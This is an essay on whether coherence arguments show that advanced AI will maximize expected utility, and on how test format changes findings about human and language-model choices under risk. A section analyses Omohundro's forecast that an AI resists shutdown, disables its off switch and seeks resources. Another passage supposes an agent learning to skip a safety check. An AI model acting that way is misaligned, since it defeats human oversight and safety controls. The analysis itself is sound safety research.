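*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) pointed out another problem with premise 1. The theorems that writers on AI had often cited as proof of the premise don't prove it. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's mentions exploitation. Arguments like the one about the two coin tickets restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

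Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they valued the two exactly equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar piles would make them prefer that pile. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar, in which case their preferences are incomplete.

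Call the egg with the dollar A+, the egg alone A, and the album B. The person prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either of them. A trader can then try this:

1. The person has A+, and the trader offers B for it. The person has no preference between them and may accept.
2. The trader offers A for B. Again the person has no preference and may accept.

Someone who accepts both offers has given up a dollar for nothing. But the person can refuse either trade without acting against any preference, whereas refusing any trade in the pizza pump meant passing up something they preferred. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, a person who turned down A+ at the first step refuses A at the second and keeps the album.

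This policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turns down X to choose later between Y and Z. It wouldn't have done so if both were worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires it to take Z, which would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent wouldn't have turned X down.

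The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. They might therefore not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences either.

Critics of Thornley reply with an easily proved theorem that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences can't go in circles. This is true, but an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences, so the theorem assumes completeness, the axiom in dispute.

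Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model behavior, though he doesn't develop the point. Developers run many copies of the same AI system, which gives his view some support. Suppose one copy declines to trade an album for an egg and a dollar, while another trades an identical album for just an egg. Each copy has followed Thornley's policy, and neither has made a bad trade by its own standards. But their owner now has an album and an egg, and could have had an album, an egg and a dollar. The owner would have a reason to make the copies rank the options consistently, or at least coordinate.

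AI systems might also acquire complete preferences from the data that developers use to align them with human values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes this data because developers usually make people choose between two alternatives and don't let them answer that the two are incomparable. A fully rational person can then appear to have limited rationality. An AI that learns from these forced choices may come to rank everything, even if nobody ever tries to exploit it. Researchers can easily assume completeness too when they measure AI preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025), for instance, defines coherent preferences as complete and transitive.

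### How much is it worth to avoid exploitation?

Bales accepts exploitation arguments for some of the axioms but finds none for continuity. Someone who violates continuity might pay a cent to avoid any risk of some disaster, whether the risk is 10%, 0.1% or far smaller. Each payment reduces the risk, so it isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may seem foolish. An AI that treated some outcome as infinitely bad could behave this way without giving anyone an easy way to take its money.

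His case against premise 2 matters more for forecasting. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be transitive, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting because hardly anyone exploits this, or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk. Similarly, the Minimalist rule in psychology makes circular judgments about German cities but loses very little accuracy as a result.

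An inconsistency in an agent's preferences does no harm unless somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the necessary trades. Perfect coherence doesn't protect an agent against lies, threats or someone with better information. An AI trying to avoid losing money on the stock market might do better to learn more about companies than to check all its preferences for circularity.

Coherence also has disadvantages. The most obvious is the computation it requires, but Bales describes another that arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it has to drop or reverse one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will give up resources to get A instead of C. But the original AI prefers C to A, so from its point of view the successor gives up resources to make things worse. Omohundro's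 self-improving machine might therefore have a reason to leave an inconsistency alone.

Bales thinks the disadvantages of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. That leaves a narrower prediction that developers, competition and AI itself will push advanced AI toward expected-utility maximization, mainly in situations that it meets often or in which someone is likely to exploit it. This prediction is much more plausible than premise 2, but it no longer supports predictions about unusual situations, where a forecaster most needs a model.

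Like Shah, Bales also thinks the model can't predict anything without restrictions on the utility function. We might get these restrictions by studying how current systems work, or by arguing that successful agents will have simple goals. But if we knew that much about an AI's goals, we might learn more from that knowledge than from the mathematics of expected utility. Bales recommends using several models, including game theory and informal accounts of goals, and trusting none of them very much.

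### Pressure toward coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) responds to Shah by defending a weaker version of the argument. She agrees that coherence rules out no behavior but points out that it can still make some behavior more likely. She also thinks that whether an agent is coherent depends on what happens inside it, because an observer can make up a utility function for almost anything.

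She illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting in the car, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, and the same utility function would fit both. But we should expect the second couple to settle their disagreement eventually and drive off.

An agent with conflicting preferences may change in the same way. Suppose it sometimes trades 15 blue balls for a red one and at other times trades a red one for 10 blue balls. Each time it makes both trades, it loses five blue balls. If it reforms, Grace expects it to settle on a rate in between, such as 12. It could also become consistent by valuing the exact sequence of trades it has been making, or by adopting an unrelated goal such as riding a dolphin, but neither seems likely. The reformed agent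 will probably want roughly what it wanted before and waste less in pursuing it. Grace concludes that pressure toward coherence is probably also pressure toward goal-directed behavior.

Her summary of the debate, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists what has to be true before this pressure can change an agent from within:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency.
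- The likely loss is large enough to be worth its attention.
- The prospect of loss moves it to become coherent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

Savage met all four conditions when he corrected one of his own Allais choices. Most people who make those choices never reconsider them. As Grace notes, hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't eliminated the Allais pattern in people, so the pressure to correct it can be very weak. An AI's developers could also apply that pressure from outside, but whether training does so is an empirical question.

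Shah and Grace largely came to agree in the comments on Grace's post that if an agent already has goals of some sort, pressure toward coherence may make it pursue them more consistently. An intelligent system without goals would not be under this pressure, and coherence arguments don't show that intelligence brings goals with it.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a more basic doubt in the same comments. He said he didn't know what it would mean for a real agent to become an expected-utility maximizer, and didn't think anyone else did, though he didn't deny that an agent with weak goals has reason to become one. Grace's reply to Shah depends on preferences inside the agent, but she describes them in terms of the agent's tendency to bring about certain outcomes. That tendency is a fact about behavior, so Shah's objection applies again.

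Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when the points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, and they are somewhat related to real health. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that such a number would be extremely useful to a doctor deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would be a bad guide for someone designing an artificial liver, because a liver has no health points at the level of its cells.

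Kokotajlo and Ngo can both be right. Kokotajlo's doctor needs only an as-if model that predicts well, which corresponds to claim 2. Ngo's liver designer needs to know how the liver works. Similarly, anyone who wants to build an AI with particular goals, or to know how it will behave under very different conditions, needs to know how the AI works.

### Which fears depend on expected utility

People care about this argument because expected-utility maximizers seem dangerous. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. More computers and energy would help it play better, so it will try to get them, regardless of whom it hurts.

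We can predict that a robot will resist shutdown or seek resources without assuming the axioms. It will resist being turned off if it keeps pursuing a goal that shutdown would interrupt, foresees the interruption, and can act to prevent it. It will seek resources if they would help with the goal and aren't too hard to get. As Shah points out, Omohundro assumes such goals from the start and derives utility maximization from them, along with the other tendencies. A robot whose only goal was to win one game tonight would have little reason to resist being turned off tomorrow, however coherent it was. Shah's twitching robot wouldn't resist at all, even though it counts as a maximizer.

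Incoherence doesn't make an agent safe, either. Suppose the robot will play 1,000 more games if it stays on, and there is a 2% chance that somebody will turn it off before the first. It can disable the off switch by giving up some games. If it maximizes the expected number of games, leaving the switch alone is worth $0.98\times 1000=980$ games, so it will give up at most 20 games to disable the switch.

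Now suppose the robot values every game equally but weights probabilities as people do, using the function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices about gains. A 98% chance then gets a weight of about 0.87, so leaving the switch alone is worth about 871 games, and the robot will give up as many as 129 to avoid being turned off. That is over six times as many as before, even though this robot violates the independence axiom.

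Expected utility adds numbers like those in the example. We need them, and therefore some version of claim 2, to predict how much the robot will sacrifice or how much risk it will take. Taken literally, Omohundro's prediction that AI will protect its utility function from modification depends even more on the theory, because the AI must have an explicit function to protect. A weaker version needs only a persistent goal, since an agent that wants to play chess has some reason to stop people from making it want something else.

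Completeness also matters for shutdown. An agent with complete preferences is neutral about its off switch only if staying on and being turned off are exactly equally good, so one extra game on either side would give it a preference. An agent that can't rank the two might stay neutral even if someone added a few games to one side, much as an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. If developers could build such an agent, it might have no reason to spend resources on causing or preventing its own shutdown.

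### From a norm to a forecast

The money pump is mainly an argument about how an agent ought to choose. Premise 2 adds the assumption that a sufficiently capable agent will choose as it ought to, which turns the argument into a forecast. Psychologists took a similar step in the 1960s when they modeled human judgment on probability theory. This analogy isn't part of the AI debate itself, but it gives a reason for caution, because the conjunction rule is a sound norm that poorly predicts how undergraduates answer the Linda problem.

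The two cases differ in their evidence. The psychologists drew their conclusion from experiments on people. Omohundro and Yudkowsky were writing about future machines far more capable than any they could test. They argued that such machines would come to follow the norm by finding and correcting their own mistakes. Few subjects in the bookbag experiments had any chance to do this, and none could rewrite their own minds.

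The errors of people and of today's AI systems are therefore only weak evidence against the forecast. But its defenders can then dismiss any counterevidence by saying that an incoherent AI isn't advanced enough yet. They could make the forecast testable by predicting a trend. If capability brings coherence, more capable models should make fewer circular choices, and a utility function fitted to some of a model's choices should predict the rest better as capability increases.

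## How the format of a test changes the verdict on people and on AI

The kind of test researchers choose can affect whether they find such a trend. Psychologists changed their tests in the same years they changed their minds about human judgment. In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky rewrote Edwards's bookbag task as a short description of a finished sample, and each person gave a single answer instead of revising an estimate after each chip was drawn.

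A test has a description format if people are told the probabilities, and an experience format if they learn them from samples or outcomes. The bookbag task falls in between, because Edwards told people what the bags contained but let them watch the sample build up.

### What changed in the laboratory

To find out whether this rewriting was typical, Lejarraga and Hertwig classified 604 experiments by how much opportunity each gave people to learn. Of these, 163 came from the research that Peterson and Beach reviewed in 1967, and 30 came from the four papers, published from 1971 to 1973, in which Kahneman and Tversky introduced their heuristics.

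| Feature of the experiments | Reviewed in 1967 | Founding papers, 1971–1973 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Gave practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used physical objects, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Asked about people, not objects | 3% | 78% |
| Median number of responses per person | 77.5 | 3 |

Kahneman later said he had fallen in love with "the psychology of single questions". The method also took little effort. While he and Tversky were working in Oregon, he could come in each morning and go through the answers students had given the day before.

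Differences in incentives or participants don't explain the change of verdict well. The older experiments offered incentives about as often as the newer ones (37% and 33%), and both relied mainly on students.

Later researchers kept the new format. The median number of responses per person was 7 in experiments on Bayesian reasoning after 1974, 16 in those on the conjunction fallacy, 7 in those on anchoring and 4.5 in those on framing. Most of these experiments used written problems and gave people no practice or feedback. Framing experiments need words because they test the effect of wording, but relying on written problems without practice means we know much less about how framing affects someone who has seen both disease programs tried many times.

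The history alone can't show that the format caused the verdict to change. Kahneman and Tversky also picked problems on which they expected resemblance and probability to disagree, so their subjects may have faced harder questions as well as fewer chances to learn. It is also impossible to compare the two groups' accuracy directly, because Edwards plotted hundreds of answers from each of five people, while Kahneman and Tversky reported the median answer of about 56 people to each version of their problem.

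Experiments that vary the format are better evidence. In one by Hertwig and Christin Schulze, adults gave the correct posterior probability in 18% of their answers when they read the figures, and in 79% when they learned them from experience. They also followed the conjunction rule more often when they learned from experience. In another experiment, Armstrong and Spaniol taught 160 people about screening tests for two imaginary diseases. People's errors were about five times as large after reading the statistics as after watching a slideshow of one patient after another. The format clearly made a difference, but experience itself may not be the reason, because anyone who tallies a series of patients ends up with natural frequencies, which make the arithmetic easier even when people read them.

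Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, use the same distinction to explain why babies seem to outdo adults. In a typical experiment, a baby watches someone draw mostly red balls from a closed box and then open it. Eight-month-olds look longer if the box turns out to hold mostly white balls, apparently because they expected red ones. Babies can't read a written problem, so experimenters have to let them watch. The comparison is a little unfair to adults, though, since the babies only had to notice that something was odd, while adults usually have to produce a number. Schulze and Hertwig treat format as one of several causes.

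### The description–experience gap

Experiments with gambles measure the effect of format more precisely. In the usual experience format, a person sees two boxes on a screen, draws payoffs from each for as long as they like, and then makes one choice that counts. In 2004 Hertwig and three colleagues gave people the same gambles in both formats. This is how many took the riskier option:

| Choice | Description | Experience |
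| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% chance of winning \$4, or \$3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning \$32, or \$3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing \$4, or a certain loss of \$3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing \$32, or a certain loss of \$3 | 36% | 72% |

The majority changed sides in three of the four problems. People who read the gambles mostly chose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight, as prospect theory says they do. People who sampled the payoffs chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little. (In the first problem, the rare outcome is winning nothing, which happens one time in five.)

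*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 such choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap between the formats averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and much smaller when both were risky.

Much of the gap comes from small samples. If an outcome has probability $p$, someone who draws $n$ times from that option will miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For an outcome with a 5% chance and 20 draws, this is

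$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$$

The median number of draws in the pooled data was also 20, but people divided them between two options. With ten draws from each, the chance of missing the 5% outcome rises to 60%. When one option was safe, people stopped sooner, after a median of 14 draws. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble with a 10% chance of \$32 has a 48% chance of never seeing the \$32. A person who has seen only zeros will sensibly take the certain \$3.

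It is hard to say whether people are more rational when they read descriptions of gambles or when they learn about them by sampling. People who read the descriptions typically chose the option with the higher expected value 55% of the time. Those who had sampled every possible outcome chose the option with the higher average in their own sample 66% of the time, and those who had missed an outcome did so 89% of the time. The last group looks the most rational even though it knew the least about the gambles. Small samples tend to exaggerate the difference between two options, which makes the choice easier.

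Sampling error can't explain the whole gap. Wulff and colleagues looked only at the trials in which people happened to see the outcomes in nearly the right proportions. The gap remained in five of the six problems that had enough of these trials.

Experience also has faults that a larger sample doesn't cure. Lejarraga and Hertwig mention hindsight bias, and people's tendency to take a sample at face value without asking how it arose. One of the experiments they cite in favor of experience illustrates a further problem. People looked at photographs and guessed whether each person was for or against the use of seat belts. With feedback, they guessed "for" about 80% of the time, which was the true rate. Without it, they guessed "for" about half the time. But if the photographs carry no information, always guessing "for" is right 80% of the time, whereas matching the true rate is right only

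$$0.8\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.2=0.68$$

or 68% of the time. The subjects had learned the base rate well and then used it badly.

### Models that read a history

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, made a similar comparison with language models. They gave 20 models and 360 people these three pairs of gambles, along with versions in which the payoffs were losses:

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs |
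| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Some prompts stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The prompts also varied in the order of the options and in whether the model had to explain its choice. This came to 324 questions per model, each asked ten times.

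They then compared the choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and three leading ones (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with this agent. Leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, had correlations below 0.5, and people had a correlation of 0.14.

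We shouldn't read 0.14 as a general measure of human rationality, because the researchers used gambles of a kind on which people are known not to maximize expected payoff. Maximizing expected payoff is also a narrower standard than maximizing expected utility. An agent whose utility is the square root of its winnings would choose option B in all three pairs. It would disagree with the payoff maximizer on two of them and still obey every axiom of expected utility theory. Conversational models also often changed their choice when the two options swapped places, which is harder to excuse because no utility function over payoffs can explain it unless the options are equally good.

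When histories replaced the stated probabilities, people chose more like a payoff maximizer, while the leading models chose less like one. The shift was moderate for the reasoning models and very large for the conversational ones. Smaller open reasoning models, which had closely matched the maximizer on written gambles, also shifted a great deal. Testing only with written gambles would therefore make people look worse, and the models look better, than testing with histories.

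Format also affects how well a fitted utility function predicts behavior in new cases. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices. For gains, Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly risk-averse with stated probabilities (an exponent of 0.93 on payoffs) and strongly risk-seeking with histories (1.57). Such estimates are rough, but the one from stated probabilities would have predicted the choices from histories poorly. GPT-5.1's exponent changed much less, from 0.87 to 1.01.

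The histories may account for some of the models' apparent decline. In the first pair of gambles, the expected payoffs differ by only 0.36, so in nearly half of histories with 20 payoffs per option, the worse option has the higher average. A model that reads such a history correctly chooses the worse option and looks irrational to anyone who scores it by the true probabilities. Many of the models did come closer to the maximizer with 100 payoffs than with 20. But people read the same kind of histories and moved in the opposite direction, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

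The most important limitation is that the models only read these histories. They didn't choose which option to draw payoffs from or when to stop, so Ge and colleagues call the effect a description–history gap rather than a description–experience gap. In people, the description–experience gap arises mainly because they stop drawing before a rare outcome has turned up, which the models could not do here. We learn from this experiment how models summarize a log that somebody else has compiled, as AI agents often have to do, but much less about how they would explore.

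### A hundred choices with feedback

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) came closer to testing how models learn from their own actions. In the study, 110 people and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose between the same two options 100 times. After each choice, they saw what both options had paid.

In one task, the safe option always paid 0. The risky option had a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10, for an expected payoff of −0.1. People took the risky option 71% of the time, and the models took it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how the prompt presented its earlier choices. In another task, the risky option usually lost 1 but sometimes won 10, and was slightly better on average than the safe one. Both people and models mostly avoided it. Judging by these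 averages, both seem to give rare outcomes too little weight.

People and the models chose very differently from one round to the next. The models mostly took whichever option had just paid more, a rule that matched between 78% and 91% of their choices on average, compared with 67% of people's. After a loss of 10, the models avoided the risky option for one round and then went back to it. People were least cautious three rounds after a loss and then gradually became more cautious. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this odd pattern to people searching for regularities in the payoffs.

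An agent that strictly follows the last-round rule responds to how often the risky option wins but not to how much it can lose. If we change the loss from 10 to 1,000, the agent will still take the risky option 90% of the time, losing an average of about 89 per round. Presumably most people would soon learn to avoid that option. Someone who had compared only the averages in the original task would have thought the models were good stand-ins for people, and would have made a terrible prediction about the new task.

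In some runs, the prompt included the full history before every choice, so a model could have averaged the payoffs. With that history, Gemini learned to prefer the better option in two of the four tasks, but GPT-4o mini mostly kept following the latest result. Neither is a reasoning model, so these results are poor evidence about the agents of late 2026, but they are a good reason to look at sequences of choices as well as averages.

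### Gambles with and without a story

Outside the laboratory, an agent seldom meets a bare gamble. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models a series of stories with three options each. One option gained half a point for certain, another had a 50% chance of one point, and the last had a 25% chance of two points, so the expected value was always the same. Each story had a version about making gains and a version about preventing losses. These are the shares of choices that went to the certain option in four of the stories:

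| Story | Gains | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last minutes of a championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

Prospect theory predicts that people take more risks to avoid losses. The models did so in the game and the border dispute, did the opposite in the career story, and hardly changed in the merger. The two models that reason before answering were no less prone to these shifts than the others. Yet in Ge and colleagues' bare gambles, the reasoning models behaved about the same whether the payoffs were gains or losses. The two experiments mostly used different models, but the contrast suggests that results from bare gambles may not carry over to realistic situations.

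But the gains and losses versions of the stories differ in more than wording. In the gains version of the championship game, the score is tied, so a guaranteed half-point lead could win the title. In the losses version, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, and half a point is useless. A coach who cares only about winning has good reason to choose differently in the two cases, so the largest framing effect in the experiment may not be a mistake.

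Payne then removed the story and gave GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 the same options in mathematical notation. In nearly every run, the models said the three options were equally good. When they had to pick one, they always picked the option with a certain outcome. Payne concludes that the models' biases come from the language of the stories.

This goes further than the evidence allows. The mathematical prompt defined the value of an outcome as equal to its size and asked for the option with the highest expected value. A correct answer shows that a model can maximize expected value on request, but not what it would maximize without a specified value function. The certain option also came first in the list, so the models may have had no preference for certainty and just picked the first of three equal options.

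A prompt can influence the choice in less obvious ways. Ge and colleagues found that most conversational models came closer to the payoff maximizer when they had to add a one-sentence explanation, but that asking for a mathematical explanation often worked less well. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes an experiment in which models read how people had responded to six coin-toss lotteries before deciding whether to accept the same lotteries. In one version people had rejected most of the lotteries, and in another they had accepted most. A model with a settled attitude toward losses should choose the same way after reading either version. If its choices follow the reported majority, a researcher who gave it only one version could mistake imitation for a preference.

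### From one prompt to many steps

Researchers can use single prompts to find out whether a model can work out an expected value, whether its choices depend on order or wording, and how it will probably answer a user who asks a similar question once. An AI agent working on a long task also decides what to look at and when to stop looking, sees the results of its actions, and has a chance to correct itself.

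Suppose a model gets 95% of a task's steps right when each is given as a separate prompt, and its mistakes are independent. The same score is compatible with very different success rates on a 20-step task, depending on whether the model can correct its mistakes. If it never notices any, its chance of completing all 20 steps without a mistake is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If feedback allows it to find and repair four mistakes out of five, its chance of finishing with none left is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%.

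Feedback can also make an agent worse. Suppose an agent can save time by skipping a safety check, but doing so has a 1% chance of causing a serious failure on each task. If it skips the check on 50 tasks, it has a 61% chance of never seeing the failure. An agent that learns from its results may then come to rely on the shortcut, even if it would have refused the shortcut after reading about the 1% risk. People who learn from samples often neglect rare events in this way. Applying this finding to AI agents is an analogy, and Horowitz and Plonsky's evidence from two small models supports it only weakly.

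*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) uses a task better suited to checking it. Agents play 120 rounds in which they can collect rewards but may lose points to one of two predators. The instructions state the rewards and the size of the loss, but the agents, like the human participants, have to learn from outcomes how likely each predator is to attack. The wording of the prompt still matters, because the "risk-averse" persona, one of several given to the agents, includes the belief that the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff. If an agent with that persona maximizes its average payoff, it may only be following instructions.

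Brunswik argued that experimenters should choose their tasks as carefully as their subjects, by sampling from the situations they want to draw conclusions about. In 1983 Edwards complained that psychologists had ignored this advice when they generalized from laboratory errors. An AI agent encounters written instructions, logs and the results of its own actions, so no single test format can represent all its situations. To learn how an agent will treat a 1% risk, a developer could state the risk in a prompt, then give the agent a log in which the failure appears once in 100 entries, and finally run it through a few hundred simulated tasks in which it may or may not encounter the failure itself.

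## Telling random error from systematic error in people and in AI

People and language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, even when the test format stays the same. This variation can make an unbiased judge look biased, even in two opposite directions at once, because it does not always average out.

In the early 1990s psychologists had two findings that seemed to contradict each other. When people revised their opinions, as in the bookbag experiments, they were underconfident, stating probabilities too close to 0.5. But when researchers compared people's confidence with how often they were right, they mostly found overconfidence. People who said they were 90% sure were typically right 70% to 80% of the time.

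Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, noticed that the two groups of researchers had sorted their data differently. One group averaged the answers across all cases with the same correct probability. The other took all the cases with the same answer and counted how often it was right. Random error can produce both the underconfidence found by the first group and the overconfidence found by the second.

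Suppose a forecaster always knows the true chance of rain, but on 40% of days her report slips to a neighboring value. Over 300 days she might give these reports:

| True chance of rain | Says 10% | Says 50% | Says 90% | Average report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (100 days) | 60 | 40 | 0 | 26% |
| 50% (100 days) | 20 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| 90% (100 days) | 0 | 40 | 60 | 74% |
| How often it rains | 20% | 50% | 80% | |

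On days with a 90% chance of rain, a forecaster reports 74% on average, so she looks underconfident. This happens because 90% is the top of her scale, so errors can only lower her report. It rains on only 80% of the days when she reports 90%, so she also looks overconfident. The reason is that some of those days really had a 50% chance of rain and she mistakenly reported a higher number.

Harvey (1997) objects that people who explain overconfidence in this way seem to use the word differently from the psychologists who set out to explain it. The dispute was still going in 2000, when *Psychological Review* published the critique *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* Asking people the same questions twice can help resolve it. The forecaster would contradict herself on about half the days. If someone gives the same answers both times and is still right only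 80% of the time when 90% sure, errors that change from one occasion to the next can't explain the overconfidence.

### How one source of error can look like several biases

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts built a general theory of probability judgment on random error, which they call probability theory plus noise. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, describe how it works. To judge the probability of an event $A$, a person recalls past cases and counts how many were cases of $A$. The person has a chance $d$ of misreading each case, so the average estimate is

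$$(1-2d)\,P(A)+d$$

The average estimate is always closer to 0.5 than $P(A)$ is. With $d=0.2$, someone who should give 0.97 in the bookbag problem will say 0.78 on average, which we call conservatism. Someone who should give a 0.02 chance of disease after a positive test will say 0.21 on average. We call this error base-rate neglect because the correct answer is low only when the disease is rare, but the cause is the same.

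The theory doesn't explain the most famous cases of base-rate neglect. Noise of this kind can't move an average past 0.5, yet 45% of the Harvard group put the chance of disease at 95%. In the engineer–lawyer problem, the median answer about Dick was 50% whether the base rate was 30% or 70%. Noise could produce this only at its maximum of $d=0.5$, where every memory would be a coin flip, but the same groups gave the right base rates when they had no description to read.

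To explain the conjunction fallacy, Costello and Watts also assume that people make more errors when they check for two things at once. They need this assumption because ordinary scatter can reverse the order of two nearly equal estimates no more than half the time, and 85% of undergraduates got the Linda problem wrong. Suppose $A$ has a probability of 0.10, and $A$ and $B$ together have a probability of 0.08. If the error rate $d$ is 0.10 for the single event and 0.15 for the pair, the average estimates are 0.18 for $A$ and 0.21 for the pair, so the pair is wrongly judged more likely.

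### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues explain the same pull toward 0.5 as a sensible correction. In their model, people judge a probability by remembering or imagining a few cases, and they allow for how few there are. If $S$ of $N$ mental samples are cases of $A$, the estimate is

$$\frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures the strength of a prior belief that treats $A$ and its opposite alike. With $\beta=1$, the person believes beforehand that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

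Their example is a fairground game in which players throw balls at coconuts. Someone imagines one throw, which hits the coconut and knocks it off its stick. The raw proportion gives a 100% chance of hitting the coconut, which is far too confident, and the correction lowers it to 2/3. The person also gives 2/3 for hitting the coconut and knocking it off, and 1/3 for hitting it without knocking it off. The correction has made these judgments incoherent, because the last two should add up to the 2/3 chance of hitting the coconut but add up to 1.

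The corrected estimates are more accurate overall. If all probabilities are equally common and the person draws three samples, the raw proportion has a mean squared error of 0.056, all of it variance. The corrected estimate has a squared bias of 0.013 and a variance of 0.020, for a total of 0.033. The correction adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance, as happens when a simple rule beats regression.

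On average, the sampler's estimate is the same as the noise theory's with

$$d=\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

so three samples with $\beta=1$ give exactly the $d=0.2$ of the earlier examples. Thirty samples with $\beta=10$ do too, so we can't work out how many samples people draw from their average answers.

Both theories predict how people will break the rules of probability. For any two events, $P(A)+P(B\text{ without }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)$ should be zero. Each of people's estimates contains an extra $d$, and two estimates are added and one is subtracted, so the result should be about $d$ instead. The extra amounts cancel if a sum has as many added terms as subtracted ones, and they come to $2d$ if it has two more added terms. People's answers fit this pattern well. The sampler also predicts that answers near 0.5 will vary more from one occasion to the next than answers near 0 or 1, and they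 do.

The theories predict different judgments of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a day is icy given that it is frosty. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the sampler predicted people's average judgments better. Which theory better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on how many samples the researchers assumed.

If the sampler model is right, random sampling in the mind produces a systematic error in people's probability estimates. Averaging a person's estimates over many occasions would remove the random variation, but the average would still be too close to 0.5.

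### Do language models make the same errors?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. For 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England, they asked separately for the probability of each event and of various combinations. All the models broke the rules of probability in the same pattern as people. When the models were asked the same question five times, their answers also varied most in the middle of the scale. Larger models were more coherent and varied less.

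Zhu and Griffiths suggest that learning to predict the next word is a kind of Bayesian inference, so a prior like the sampler's could be pulling the answers toward 0.5. This is a conjecture, and their results fit the noise theory equally well. Even a model that answered 0.5 to every question would break the rules of probability in the same pattern.

Later models' judgments look less like people's. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 people who had judged Biden's and Trump's chances in various states before the 2020 election. The study ran GPT-5 once for each person, telling it to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state. People rated a combination of two results as more likely than at least one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. In 37% of their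 errors, people rated the combination above both parts, which GPT-5 almost never did.

Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's errors differ from people's in kind, not just in how noisy they are. Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. The probabilities GPT-5 gave for Trump and Biden winning a state added up almost exactly to 100%, while people's totals were off from 100% by 25 points on average. But GPT-5 had access to its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so its answer for the first candidate in a state was still available when it judged the second.

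Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, put every question to the model in a separate conversation. In one problem, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The model estimates the chance of closure, the chance that one of the sources is a careful one, and the chance of closure if that source is careful or careless. The answers should satisfy

$$P(\text{closes})=P(\text{careful})\,P(\text{closes}\mid\text{careful})+P(\text{careless})\,P(\text{closes}\mid\text{careless})$$

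The correct figures are $0.307=0.258\times 0.114+0.742\times 0.374$. Of seven recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps between the two sides, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

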